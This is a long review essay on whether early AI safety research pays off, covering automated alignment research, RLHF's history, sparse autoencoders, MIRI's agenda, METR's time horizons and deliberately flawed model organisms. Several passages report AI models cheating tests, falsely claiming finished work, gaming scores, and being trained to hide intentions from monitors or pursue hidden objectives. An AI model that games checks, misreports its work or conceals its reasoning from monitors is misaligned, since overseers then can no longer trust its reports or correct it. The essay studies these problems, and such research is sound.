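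Another reader, Charbel-Raphaël, guessed that short timelines make long-term research about ten times less useful. He accepted that a half-finished paper is probably better than nothing, but thought people might do more good by working on existing AI systems or policy. A mistaken agenda could also mislead AI researchers. He suspected that the argument appealed to theorists partly because it justified what they were already doing.

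An agenda could plausibly have a 20% chance of being taken up by somebody with enough computing power and a 50% chance of pointing in a useful direction. Its expected value would then be a tenth of what it would be if both were certain. Raising the first chance to 60% would triple that value. Someone with a promising but obscure theory might therefore do more good by spending the next few months explaining it clearly than by extending it.

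### Preparing for automation

In *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research distinguishes between two kinds of automation. In pipeline automation, AI carries out a procedure that people have designed, such as generating test questions or labelling the parts of a network. In research automation, AI also comes up with the ideas. He thought people could automate many pipelines with the AI systems they already had, but was much more sceptical about automating research.

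His stages of research automation begin with AI that helps with basic tasks, such as extending a list of examples, but has no good new ideas. They end with AI that can work for months on a loosely defined project and has ideas as good as a leading researcher's. On this scale, the Kirgis agents' engineering was well past the early stages, but their judgement was not good enough for even a six-day open-ended project.

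Hobbhahn expects AI systems as good as top human researchers to make almost all of this preparation obsolete. He still thinks it is worthwhile because the aim is a head start of at least a few months, so that each generation of AI can immediately help make the next one safer. If a pipeline takes a year to build and a new model appears every six months, a team that starts only when AI is good enough will miss two generations.

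He recommends writing well-defined project proposals for AI systems to carry out later, especially for research that many agents can do at once. In some fields, he thinks researchers should spend a meaningful share of their time on this instead of running projects themselves. People also need measures of success that AI can't easily game, because they will have little time to examine each of thousands of results.

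A funder could try this on a small scale. Hobbhahn sketches a $2.5 million grant to automate one safety method, with $1 million for staff, $1.1 million for experiments and $400,000 for a final test. That test would double the computing budget with each run, ending with runs of $50,000, $100,000 and $200,000. If safety improved predictably with spending, the funder would pay for larger runs. Otherwise she could close the project or try again with a similar budget.

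### Can people tell whether the research is right?

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, treats evaluation as a central obstacle to automating alignment research. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, he sorts research by how people judge it:

- Some research aims to improve a number, as in the August experiment.
- "Normal science" asks whether a hypothesis fits the data or a proof is correct, and people have a good record of judging such claims.
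- Conceptual research offers neither experiments nor proofs to rely on, so people have to judge it by thinking about it. Carlsmith includes philosophy and forecasting the distant future here, where people have a much weaker record of reaching agreement.

He recommends automating experimental alignment research first. AI systems could then do a huge amount of work testing evaluation methods, which would help people automate conceptual research later. This is compatible with Jenner's advice, because people can do the conceptual work that will take longest to automate while AI takes over more of the experiments. People may be no better at judging their own conceptual research than AI's, but starting early gives critics more years to find mistakes in it.

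In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) worry mainly about undetected mistakes. They argue that research done by AI could produce a convincing but wrong conclusion that the next system is safe, even if no AI system deliberately sabotages the work. Human research contains errors too, but they expect errors in AI research to be harder to catch. Training that rewards AI for human approval leaves the errors that people are least likely to notice. AI may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as giving a test file a name that reveals to the model that it is being tested.

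Today's models already misreport their work on some hard tasks. When Claude Opus 4.7 faced impossible coding tasks, it tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default. GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed such tasks in 29% of samples. In the August experiment, Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4% of cases, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged method to get a better score by chance.

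Correct studies can still mislead people if they share a weakness. Suppose a team thinks an AI system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, then runs ten tests, each of which a safe system is twice as likely to pass. If the tests are independent and the system passes them all, the odds that it is safe are 1,024 to 1, a probability of about 99.9%. If all ten rely on the same assumption and so amount to a single test, the odds are only 2 to 1, or about 67%. AI systems doing research are more likely to produce ten versions of one test if they have the same training than a varied group of people would be.

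*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* adds that the relative speed of alignment and capabilities research matters. A company can train a more capable model, measure the improvement and try again. It can't safely learn whether a powerful system is aligned by giving it the chance to cause a catastrophe. If AI therefore speeds up capabilities research more than alignment research, alignment could fall behind even while it advances faster than ever.

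Geoffrey Irving co-authored the Bowkis paper but also co-founded Resolution, which plans to rely heavily on automated research. It hopes that combining theory with experiments will give people two ways to filter out false progress. If 20% of bad ideas pass an experimental check and 30% pass a theoretical one, only 6% pass both, provided the checks are independent. The organisation wants to raise $100–150 million at first, but isn't confident that automation will work in time.

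People can start improving how they evaluate AI-written research now. A team could plant known errors in AI-written papers and count how many of them expert reviewers find with and without AI assistance. The results would show which kinds of research people can safely leave to AI, and would give researchers a score to improve, which they currently lack for this problem.

### What still takes calendar time

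AI researchers can speed up a project's thinking, programming and computing, but they can't shorten the time it takes to observe systems in use. The eight-year project to develop a test for hidden goals includes four years of this observation. If AI did the rest ten times as fast, the project would take 4.4 years. At a thousand times the speed, it would still take just over four years.

If companies keep detailed records of how their systems behave now, researchers could shorten that wait by checking a future test against old cases. One of Nesov's readers made a similar point about research on ageing, which largely consists of collecting data on very slow processes. The more data people collect over the years, the more AI will have to work with when it takes over the research.

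Slow experiments also limit how often researchers can learn from their mistakes. In the August experiment, five agents tried about 150 methods for each failure, or about 30 per agent if they shared the work equally. If each trial took two weeks instead of half an hour, 30 rounds would take more than a year. The agents could run all 150 trials at once, but they couldn't use earlier results to choose later methods. Chen and colleagues warn that harder failures may appear only when a system works for days at a time, and that alignment could then improve more slowly than capabilities. They suggest training AI to predict which experiments will succeed, so that researchers run only the most promising ones.

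AI may do more to shorten theoretical work. Soares expected alignment theory to take decades partly because new generations of researchers have to replace those who learned the old concepts. AI systems don't need years of study, but they may inherit the old concepts from the literature. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods the agents proposed used one published technique. When Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that an AI judge rated as novel, the agents found some that scored at least as well on the main benchmarks. In a separate behavioural test, a novel method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy. AI systems can therefore depart from the literature when people require it, but this is still far from replacing a field's basic concepts.

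Human review takes time too. The agents in the August experiment wrote up 1,601 methods. A careful expert might spend two days on each, so reviewing them all would take one person about 13 working years. AI reviewers could narrow the list, but their reliability is uncertain. In the Kirgis study, the agents' own reviewer never accepted either paper, but both papers were bad, so we can't tell whether it would have accepted a good one.

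Institutions may be slower still. Hobbhahn expects that improving hardware and physical security will take months or years, as will changing an organisation's culture. AI could draft a law in minutes, but legislators would still have to debate it and agencies would have to hire people to enforce it. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist has called for mandatory safety rules and a voluntary slowdown by AI companies. A slowdown would leave more time to put rules in place and do research.

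A safety method that needs a large share of a company's computing power will compete for it with product development and capabilities research, and the competition will be fiercest when AI research is moving fastest. Researchers who want a company to use such a method during that period should get its leaders to commit the computing power beforehand.

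## Has early safety research compounded so far?

AI companies have adopted one early safety method on a large scale. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) described how to train AI systems on people's judgements of their behaviour, and five years later OpenAI used a descendant of this method to make ChatGPT. Interpretability research and the mathematical programme of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) are also old enough to show whether early work compounded. In each case, it matters what later work used the research, how long that took, and whether other people would have done the same research anyway.

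### Teaching AI systems what people prefer

Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding it for good results, so somebody has to specify the reward. Nobody knows how to write a formula that rewards a robot for cleaning a table properly. A formula that only roughly describes the goal often produces behaviour that earns the reward without doing what people wanted. Christiano and colleagues linked this difficulty to the worry that AI systems will pursue goals different from ours. Their method learns the reward from people, in three steps that run at the same time:

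1. The system acts, and the software records clips of its behaviour lasting one to two seconds.
2. A person watches two clips and picks the better one.
3. A neural network learns to give each clip a score that predicts these choices, and the system trains to earn high scores.

If two clips have scores r₁ and r₂, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is

e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂)

If one clip scores two points more than another, a person is expected to prefer it about 88% of the time. Because the network scores clips in place of the person, people had to judge less than 1% of what the system did. About an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

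The move from simulated robots to chatbots took five years. Christiano tried the method on a language model in mid-2017, but the results didn't look promising enough to scale up. His colleagues at OpenAI finished a first project with better language models in 2019. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) then used the method to make GPT-3 follow many kinds of instructions, with about 40 contractors writing and ranking answers. The contractors preferred the new model, InstructGPT, to the original GPT-3 even when InstructGPT was more than 100 times smaller. OpenAI trained ChatGPT with the same methods but collected the data slightly differently.

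Other researchers have built on the method directly. *InstructionCP* (2024) describes several successors. One, Direct Preference Optimization, keeps the formula above but needs no separate scoring network. Another, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, needs only a judgement of whether each answer is desirable. Ouyang and colleagues also call preference learning a building block of several proposals for aligning AI that is more capable than people. One of these is debate, in which AI systems argue and a person judges.

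This is compounding in the sense that later work built on earlier work, but it is less clear that the early start helped. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) wrote that before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought that training AI with expensive human judgements was impractical, so they had little interest in how it might fail. He developed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) so that people could start work on its failures. He still thinks this was valuable, because researchers rarely make progress on hard problems before they have put basic solutions into practice.

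He also acknowledged that debate and similar methods turned out to need language models about a hundred times larger than he had expected. He might therefore have done better to let others develop preference learning when they needed it, and to work in the meantime on ideas he could test on small models. He found this the most convincing argument against the impact of his work, and it is a clear example of nearsightedness.

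Somebody else would almost certainly have developed preference learning eventually. Christiano and colleagues credited the basic approach to research from 2012 and 2014, and described their contribution as making it work with modern neural networks on much harder tasks. The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now* mentions that DeepMind had recently introduced Sparrow, another chatbot trained with human feedback. Sparrow isn't independent evidence that others would have developed the method, though, since three of the six people who wrote the 2017 paper worked at DeepMind. By Bostrom's measure, the work's value depends on how much sooner the method arrived because of it, and nobody knows whether that was months or years.

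### Did it also speed up AI development?

Safety research can bring dangerous AI closer if it makes AI products more useful, because better products attract money and competitors. That leaves the safety field less time, which hurts research that has to be done in sequence the most, as Soares argued.

Preference learning is the main example because the same result can look like progress in both safety and capabilities. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT invented information about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%) on tasks where it should have used only the text it was given. They also found that preference learning made models more helpful to users than a hundredfold increase in size did, while the final training runs took less than 2% of the computing power GPT-3 needed. They presented this as good news for alignment, but a company interested only in sales would have found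 it equally attractive. The method also made the model more obedient to harmful instructions, and InstructGPT produced more toxic text than GPT-3 models of the same size when people told it to be as biased as possible.

According to MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here’s where it came from* (2023), ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months by some estimates, and Microsoft began building the technology into Office and Bing under a $10 billion deal. A critic commenting on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as an extra $10 billion of investment, and attributed at least half of that effect to preference learning.

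Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was easy to use and because the public hadn't noticed how much language models had improved. He thought OpenAI could have achieved nearly the same effect by training the model to imitate good conversations. He cited comparisons between two earlier OpenAI models, one trained on highly rated examples and the other with preference learning, which showed a real but modest difference. The critic pointed to Bing's chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, which behaved so badly that the critic considered it commercially unviable. If Microsoft had trained Sydney without preference learning, then preference learning might be what made ChatGPT viable. But this account of Sydney's training was a guess, and other commenters thought Microsoft had just trained it poorly.

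Christiano and the critic came closer to agreeing when they used the same units. The critic put total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, so $10 billion was an increase of 2–5%. Christiano was willing to accept that estimate, but they still disagreed about how much sooner transformative AI would arrive. The table converts their estimates into work the safety field would lose, taking "a few days" as three.

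| Estimate | How much sooner AI arrives | Loss to a field of 1,000 | Loss to a field of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, for his own work at OpenAI | A few days | 8 researcher-years | 82 researcher-years |
| Christiano, for the release of ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks | 19–77 researcher-years | 190–770 researcher-years |
| The critic, for ChatGPT | 8–16 weeks | 154–308 researcher-years | 1,540–3,080 researcher-years |

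Suppose the early work made preference learning practical two years sooner, and 100 people spent those years studying its failures. The field would gain 200 researcher-years, far more than it would lose on Christiano's estimate for his own work. On the critic's estimate, a field of 10,000 people would lose four to eight times as much as it gained, even if preference learning caused only half the speed-up. The comparison also depends on how valuable the work is at each date.

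Another commenter argued that the research couldn't have been good, whether or not companies would have done it anyway. If they would have, it made no difference, and if they wouldn't have, it did harm by advancing capabilities. Christiano replied that doing something sooner and in a different way does make a difference, and that a harmful side effect has to be weighed against the benefits. His reply is correct, but it means he can't use inevitability to excuse the harm while claiming full credit for the benefits. If somebody would have developed the method two years later, both the harm and the benefits are limited to the effects of having it two years earlier.

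He also argued that holding back such methods would have led people to underestimate AI for longer and then to catch up abruptly. This argument has some support. Even MIRI, which is very pessimistic about AI, reported that ChatGPT's release seemed to have made policymakers and the public more willing to discuss the risk of extinction, and called this a "glimmer of hope". So it is hard to say even whether an earlier ChatGPT was good or bad. The evidence supports a speed-up of weeks more than one of years, and it doesn't settle whether the research did more good than harm. Christiano thought the better argument against safety researchers at OpenAI was that they helped train large language models in the first place.

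### Looking inside neural networks

Interpretability has produced a longer chain of research in which each stage built on the one before. In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues at OpenAI described "circuits" in a network that recognises images. In one of them, detectors for wheels and windows fed into a detector for cars. But many neurons responded to several unrelated things, so nobody could understand the network by studying its neurons one at a time.

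From 2023, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere tackled this problem with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that takes a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it runs, and rewrites them as sums of a few patterns from a large dictionary. Researchers call these patterns features and hope that each matches a concept people can recognise. In 2024, Anthropic extracted millions of features from one of its commercial models. In 2025, it used a related method to trace how features combine to produce an answer, and found that a model writing a poem chose a line's rhyme before writing the line.

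Going from circuits to traced computations took five years, with stages of one to three years. This is closer to the time scale of Ord's business examples than to the 25 years in Soares's model, though interpretability is largely experimental and his argument was about theory. Results from this summer, such as the "global workspace" that Gurnee and colleagues reported in July 2026, are too recent to have led to much further work. (The term comes from theories of consciousness, where it means information that many parts of a mind can use at once.)

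Interpretability has also found practical use. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, some of them with the help of sparse autoencoders. Later that year, Anthropic used interpretability in its pre-release assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5, partly to study whether the model recognised when it was being tested.

A line of research can also grow quickly but turn out to be disappointing. In April 2024, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had two main goals: to apply sparse autoencoders to larger models and to understand them better (Nanda 2024, *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*). Its members improved the technique in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues). Training a full set of autoencoders was too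 expensive for most outside researchers, so Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released Gemma Scope, a free collection for Google's open models.

The next year, the same team tested whether the technique was useful. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reasoned that if sparse autoencoders were ever going to help with ambitious goals, such as detecting deception, they should already make possible something that was difficult without them. The team compared the autoencoders with linear probes at recognising harmful requests, including ones disguised with jailbreaks. Linear probes are simple classifiers that learn from labelled examples how much weight to give each activation.

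The researchers trained both kinds of detector on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks absent from the training data. The linear probes were nearly perfect even on the unfamiliar prompts. A detector that used a single feature couldn't fit the training examples. One that used about 20 features fit them but did distinctly worse than the linear probes on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

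Smith and colleagues said these results alone wouldn't have changed their plans, but other groups had found similar problems on other tasks. They shifted effort from improving sparse autoencoders to other work, such as studying models deliberately trained to deceive. They also suspected the whole field had invested too much in the technique.

Later evidence mostly supports the DeepMind team. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods could match several of the technique's apparent successes, though two members of the DeepMind team also co-wrote it. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested sparse autoencoders on artificial data whose true features were known, and they recovered only 9% of those features. The technique still helped Smith and colleagues notice that their harmful and harmless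 prompts differed in irrelevant ways, such as ending in brackets, which a detector could have relied on instead of harmfulness. They expect it to remain useful for investigating puzzling behaviour.

Follow-up work shows that research was influential, but influential research can lead people in the wrong direction as easily as the right one. Judged by how much research built on them, sparse autoencoders would have seemed a great success in 2024. The DeepMind test is therefore a better example of usefully guiding later research than much of the work it called into question. The test also benefited from earlier work, because the team could adapt the autoencoders it had already built for Gemma Scope.

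It is harder to judge whether interpretability would have developed without the safety community. Academics were studying the insides of neural networks well before 2020, and companies have commercial reasons to understand their products. But building dictionaries for large models takes a great deal of computing power, so safety teams at AI companies probably made at least the largest studies happen sooner.

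### MIRI's mathematical programme

MIRI was founded in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because its founders assumed that greater intelligence would bring better morals. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders, concluded that this assumption was completely wrong, and MIRI turned to alignment around 2003. From about 2006 to 2012 it mostly built communities of people interested in existential risk and careful reasoning. In 2013 it began to concentrate on agent foundations, while also trying to help the new alignment field outside MIRI get off to a good start.

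The programme aimed to find the right concepts before anyone built a powerful AI system. For instance, ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. No real system does, and an AI that has to predict what another program will do can't always run that program to find out.

MIRI's best-known answer was logical induction, published by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues in 2016. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. Each probability is like the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true. If a ticket costs 30 cents, a trader who can tell that the statement is more than 30% likely to be true can profit by buying it. Logical induction sets prices so that no trader using a practical method of calculation can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount, so the prices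 eventually reflect every pattern such a trader could exploit. The algorithm is far too slow for real use, but it showed that a reasoner with limited computing power could meet this standard.

Other people would probably not have done this work soon, since so few were trying, but its influence on the methods companies use now is difficult to find. Ouyang and colleagues cite a 2015 theoretical paper by Soares and colleagues as an example of how abstract alignment research had been, and contrast it with their own work on a commercial product. A MIRI employee, giving a personal opinion in a discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, called the agent foundations team "a slam dunk at the time" and thought many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency. Influence on how people think about the problem is harder to measure than influence on training methods, and insiders can more easily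 overestimate it.

In 2017 MIRI moved most of its effort to a new programme that involved more engineering. Three years later, Soares wrote that this programme had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. He was describing the programme that had replaced agent foundations as MIRI's priority, though people sometimes take his comment as a verdict on agent foundations itself.

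MIRI says it turned to policy and communication in 2023 because it had lost hope that anyone would find technical solutions in time, and because the public had responded better than expected to warnings about AI. Most of its researchers answered a poll that autumn, and their median estimate was nine years until AGI. MIRI now wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, partly to give researchers more time. One senior member, Lisa Thiergart, disagreed with the change and argued that research was still what MIRI did best in the long run.

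MIRI closed its agent foundations team in 2024, according to *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* by abramdemski (2024), who lost his job as a result. A member of MIRI's communications staff, replying to a post by Roko, said that MIRI still did some alignment research, but much less than before.

The closure doesn't prove that the mathematics was wrong or useless. If deep theory takes 25 years, as Soares thought possible, a programme that began in 2013 would finish in 2038. An institute that expects AGI in about nine years would then have good reason to stop. In that case, the work was a reasonable bet on long timelines that lost value as expected timelines shortened. It could still prove useful if AI systems continue the unfinished agenda, as Nesov hopes. So far, though, it is the weakest of the three examples of compounding.

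### What three chosen cases cannot show

These programmes are famous, so they are unrepresentative. Tracing safety research back from ChatGPT leads to the paper behind it, but not to the projects from 2017 that nobody used. If one early project in twenty had a large effect on later work, someone who looked only at the three best-known projects could still find three successes and conclude that early research nearly always compounds. Including MIRI's programme corrects for this only slightly, because it is well known too.

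Most of what we know about the alternatives also comes from participants. Christiano judged his own research, Google DeepMind its own decision, and MIRI its own strategy. All three admitted mistakes, which is a reason to trust them, but none could observe what would have happened without their work. The cases aren't independent either. Christiano and Leike worked on both the 2017 paper and InstructGPT, and some of the people involved moved between OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic.

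The final outcome is also unknown, because advanced AI hasn't arrived yet. Preference learning could become the basis of a method for controlling much stronger systems, or it could lead those systems to hide their faults. We can't determine which by counting papers or products in 2026.

A better study would start with a complete list of projects that funders supported in, say, 2015 to 2017, and choose 50 at random. Reviewers could then trace who used each result and look for similar work that began independently. They could compare these projects with proposals the same funders rejected, since some of that research will have happened elsewhere or later. The study would estimate how often early projects influence later ones, but it still wouldn't measure their effect on safety.

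### Ord's advice after a decade

In a 2014 essay, Ord advised people to give more attention to growth and direction for about ten years, and then to emphasise object-level research. In January 2026, a curator of the Effective Altruism Forum republished the essay and asked readers to vote on whether the community should have invested more in growth at the expense of research over the past decade.

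One voter hesitated to criticise what looked like a marked success, but thought the effective altruism movement still had too little talent and power for big problems and had several times taken resources away from promising growth efforts. Another recommended learning from the School for Moral Ambition, which encourages people to choose meaningful careers over highly paid ones. A third said their answer mostly reflected a belief that people with short AI timelines dominate the discussion more than they should. The voters chose to take part, and the question covered the whole movement, not just AI safety.

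People also disagree about whether growth was good for the movement. In *My disagreements with CEA’s approach to stewarding EA*, hbesceli (2026) objects to the Centre for Effective Altruism's growth-centred approach and worries that the community has become more ideological and less interested in finding the truth. Ord had warned that rapid growth could have this kind of effect.

Figures for AI safety broadly support Ord's claim about growth. The technical field has grown by about 21% a year. If existing members caused all of that growth, one person recruited in 2014 would have led to about seven by 2024, who together would have done about 30 person-years of work. Recruitment would then have produced ten times as much work as it took, as Ord guessed, provided that finding the first person took no more than three person-years. But many newcomers probably joined because of news about AI, especially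 after ChatGPT, and to that extent recruitment produced less work than this estimate.

Ord's advice to postpone object-level research has a mixed record. Christiano's misjudgement about debate and the failure of MIRI's 2017 programme are what we would expect from nearsightedness. But preference learning is an obvious counterexample. It was object-level research done in the middle of the decade Ord had set aside for other things, and it changed the field's direction more than any essay on priorities did. The DeepMind team also found its new direction by running an experiment.

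Ord could reply that he had allowed for early research that helps set direction. This defence is too easy to apply once the results are known, since any success can be called course setting and any failure premature object-level work. It is fair in Christiano's case, because he says he took up preference learning to get others working on its failures. MIRI's own account of its engineering programme doesn't support the same defence, because it describes the programme as a set of alignment research directions rather than a test to guide others.

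The decade's evidence therefore supports a narrower version of Ord's advice. Early experiments were worth doing when they needed few resources and their results could change what many other people worked on. The 2017 experiments with human feedback needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human judgement for each task, plus the researchers' time and computing power. MIRI spent about three years on its engineering programme before deciding that the programme should no longer be the institute's main effort.

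## Which current lines of research meet the criteria?

Everyone now knows which early experiments of the past decade redirected other people's work. A funder choosing between projects in late 2026 has no such hindsight, but she can ask five questions about each line of research:

- Does it guide an open decision? (This condenses the six criteria for research that guides later choices.)
- Does it add to later capacity, by leaving people, tools or data that others will use?
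- Is it sequential, so that extra people later can't make up for a late start?
- Could AI systems soon do it as well as people?
- How fast does it go out of date?

Research benefits from an early start if it guides a decision, adds capacity or has many stages. Research that AI could soon do can be delayed with little loss. A result that will be out of date within months is worth having only if somebody uses it before then.

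The table gives one set of answers for seven lines of research. The last row, repairing a single fault, is there for contrast.

| Line of research | Guides an open decision? | Adds to later capacity? | Sequential? | Could AI soon do it? | Goes out of date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring capabilities | Yes: companies tie safeguards to thresholds | Partly: tasks and human timings carry over | Little: many people can write tasks at once | Partly: AI designs tests poorly | Readings in months, methods in years |
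| Experiments on deliberately flawed models | Sometimes: they show which checks work | Yes: other teams can reuse the models | Partly: testing a check needs a flawed model first | Largely: many experiments are short and have a score | In a few years, as real flaws change |
| Keeping written reasoning informative | Yes: companies are choosing designs now | Yes: monitors depend on readable reasoning | Little, but early choices limit later ones | Partly: AI can run experiments but not agree a standard | Findings in months, a standard in years |
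| Theory of alignment | Rarely: few decisions wait for it | Yes, if somebody continues it | Yes: later ideas need earlier concepts | Unclear: nobody can score the results easily | Slowly, if the concepts are right |
| Verifying AI agreements | Yes: it affects which terms governments can accept | Yes: equipment and trained inspectors | Yes: design, testing, manufacture, negotiation | Partly: AI can't shorten manufacture or build trust | In years, unless AI training changes |
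| Safety cases | Yes: whether to release a model | Partly: methods and reviewers carry over | Partly: the evidence has to come first | Partly: AI drafts better than it judges | A case with each model, the method in years |
| Strategy research | Sometimes: if a decision-maker is listening | Little, apart from experienced analysts | Rarely | Partly: judging arguments is still hard for AI | In months or years |
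| Fixing one fault in one released model | No: the company already knows what to do | Little, unless it leaves a reusable test | No | Often | When the company retires the model |

The answers don't add up to a score, because one of them can outweigh the rest. For example, a measurement of a model's capabilities goes out of date quickly, but a company deciding next month whether to release a model needs this month's measurement.

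### Measuring what AI systems can do

METR introduced its best-known measure, the time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It expresses an AI system's ability as the length of task, in human working time, that the system completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. Skilled professionals attempt software tasks, and METR records how long the successful attempts take.
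2. The AI system attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the system's chance of success from the human time.
4. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

One way to write such a curve is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and k sets how steeply success falls on longer tasks. If h is two hours and k is 1, the system succeeds on 33% of four-hour tasks and 80% of half-hour tasks.

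The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an AI system can work alone. It also doesn't mean the system has an even chance on every task of that length. GPT-5's horizon was about two and a quarter hours, but on tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The measure has influenced how people think about the future. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, calls its chart a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, a large review of the evidence on AI risk. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, writes that the AI Futures Project, whose forecasts many people in the field use, called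 the benchmark the best available for extrapolating to very capable AI.

However, the best models soon became too capable for the tasks to measure reliably. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228, and raised the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. Claude Opus 4.6 came out the next month and solved some of the hardest. METR put its horizon at 12 hours, but Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, pointed out that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. In March METR (2026) estimated that correcting for errors in the human times might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, though it couldn't rule out anything from 0 to 60%. On 8 May, a little over three months after enlarging the collection, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

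How long a collection of tasks stays useful depends on how far it reaches beyond the best current model:

useful life = doubling time × log₂(longest horizon it can measure / best current horizon)

If horizons double every four months, a collection of tasks that reaches eight times the current best horizon stays useful for a year. Its replacement must reach eight times further to last another year. Starting from 16 hours, the first collection would need tasks that take people 128 hours, or more than three working weeks. At $100 an hour, three human attempts at each of 30 such tasks would cost about $1.2 million. Keeping the measure useful becomes more expensive each time, and METR may have to rely more on estimates of how long people would take.

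Another METR update, published in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), concluded that the capabilities it studied were also getting harder to measure. The update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. Yet newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level METR called "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both findings can be true only if a design can pass METR's bar without being useful to its staff. People still have to design the next tests, which is the part of this work that keeps it useful.

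Some measurements now bear directly on decisions. Anthropic has set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI) that by then the company plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development. In August, Anthropic said it didn't believe its models had reached the threshold. METR then studied the company's internal data for 11 weeks and estimated that, as of October, Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

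METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI. On a simple reading, AI alone then made progress 1.8 times as fast, just short of the threshold, but the range is about 1.2 to 2.6. Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the company had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure, so outsiders can't settle the question. The measurement can still guide the decision, because work on safeguards that take months to build has to start before anyone is sure. A company could remove much of the ambiguity by starting that work when the upper end of the range crosses the threshold.

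METR's time horizon chart is influential, but its accuracy is disputed. Witkin argues that the time horizon is almost no help in judging whether AI will replace human workers, because the tasks are unrealistic and METR used a small, biased sample of people to time them. METR acknowledges that it needs tasks computers can score, which leaves out work that needs judgement. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the chart with data from inside AI companies. He calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

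If the gap stayed at 33-fold and horizons doubled every four months, someone who relied on the chart would expect AI to be able to do real research tasks about 20 months before it actually could. Naam thinks the gap is widening, which would make the error larger. An error of 20 months matters to a funder choosing between a two-year project and a six-year one, which is a strong reason to pay for measurements of real work as well as longer benchmark tasks.

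### Models with a deliberate flaw

To check whether a test for hidden goals works, researchers train models to have a known flaw and see whether the test finds it. They can't check the test on a model if they don't know whether it has hidden goals. They call the deliberately flawed models "model organisms", after the flies and mice that biologists use to study disease.

Anthropic knew what objective it had hidden in its 2025 experiment, so it could tell which teams had found it. Some of the successful teams had used interpretability tools. That was a good reason to include such tools in the assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5 later that year, although the company might have included them anyway.

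A newer study uses flawed models to test a repair instead of a detector. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe three models whose written reasoning had become less useful to someone monitoring them, each for a different reason:

- One had learned to compress its reasoning.
- Another had learned to hide its intentions from a monitor.
- The third had trained on artificial documents that made its reasoning less revealing.

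The researchers then gave each model extra training that rewarded reasoning for being informative about the model's final output. They measured this with mutual information:

information in the reasoning = uncertainty about the output before reading it − uncertainty after

Suppose an answer is equally likely to be harmful or harmless, which is one bit of uncertainty. Reasoning that leaves the odds at 50–50 provides no information about which it will be. If reading the reasoning lets someone predict correctly 90% of the time, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the reasoning provides about 0.53 bits of information.

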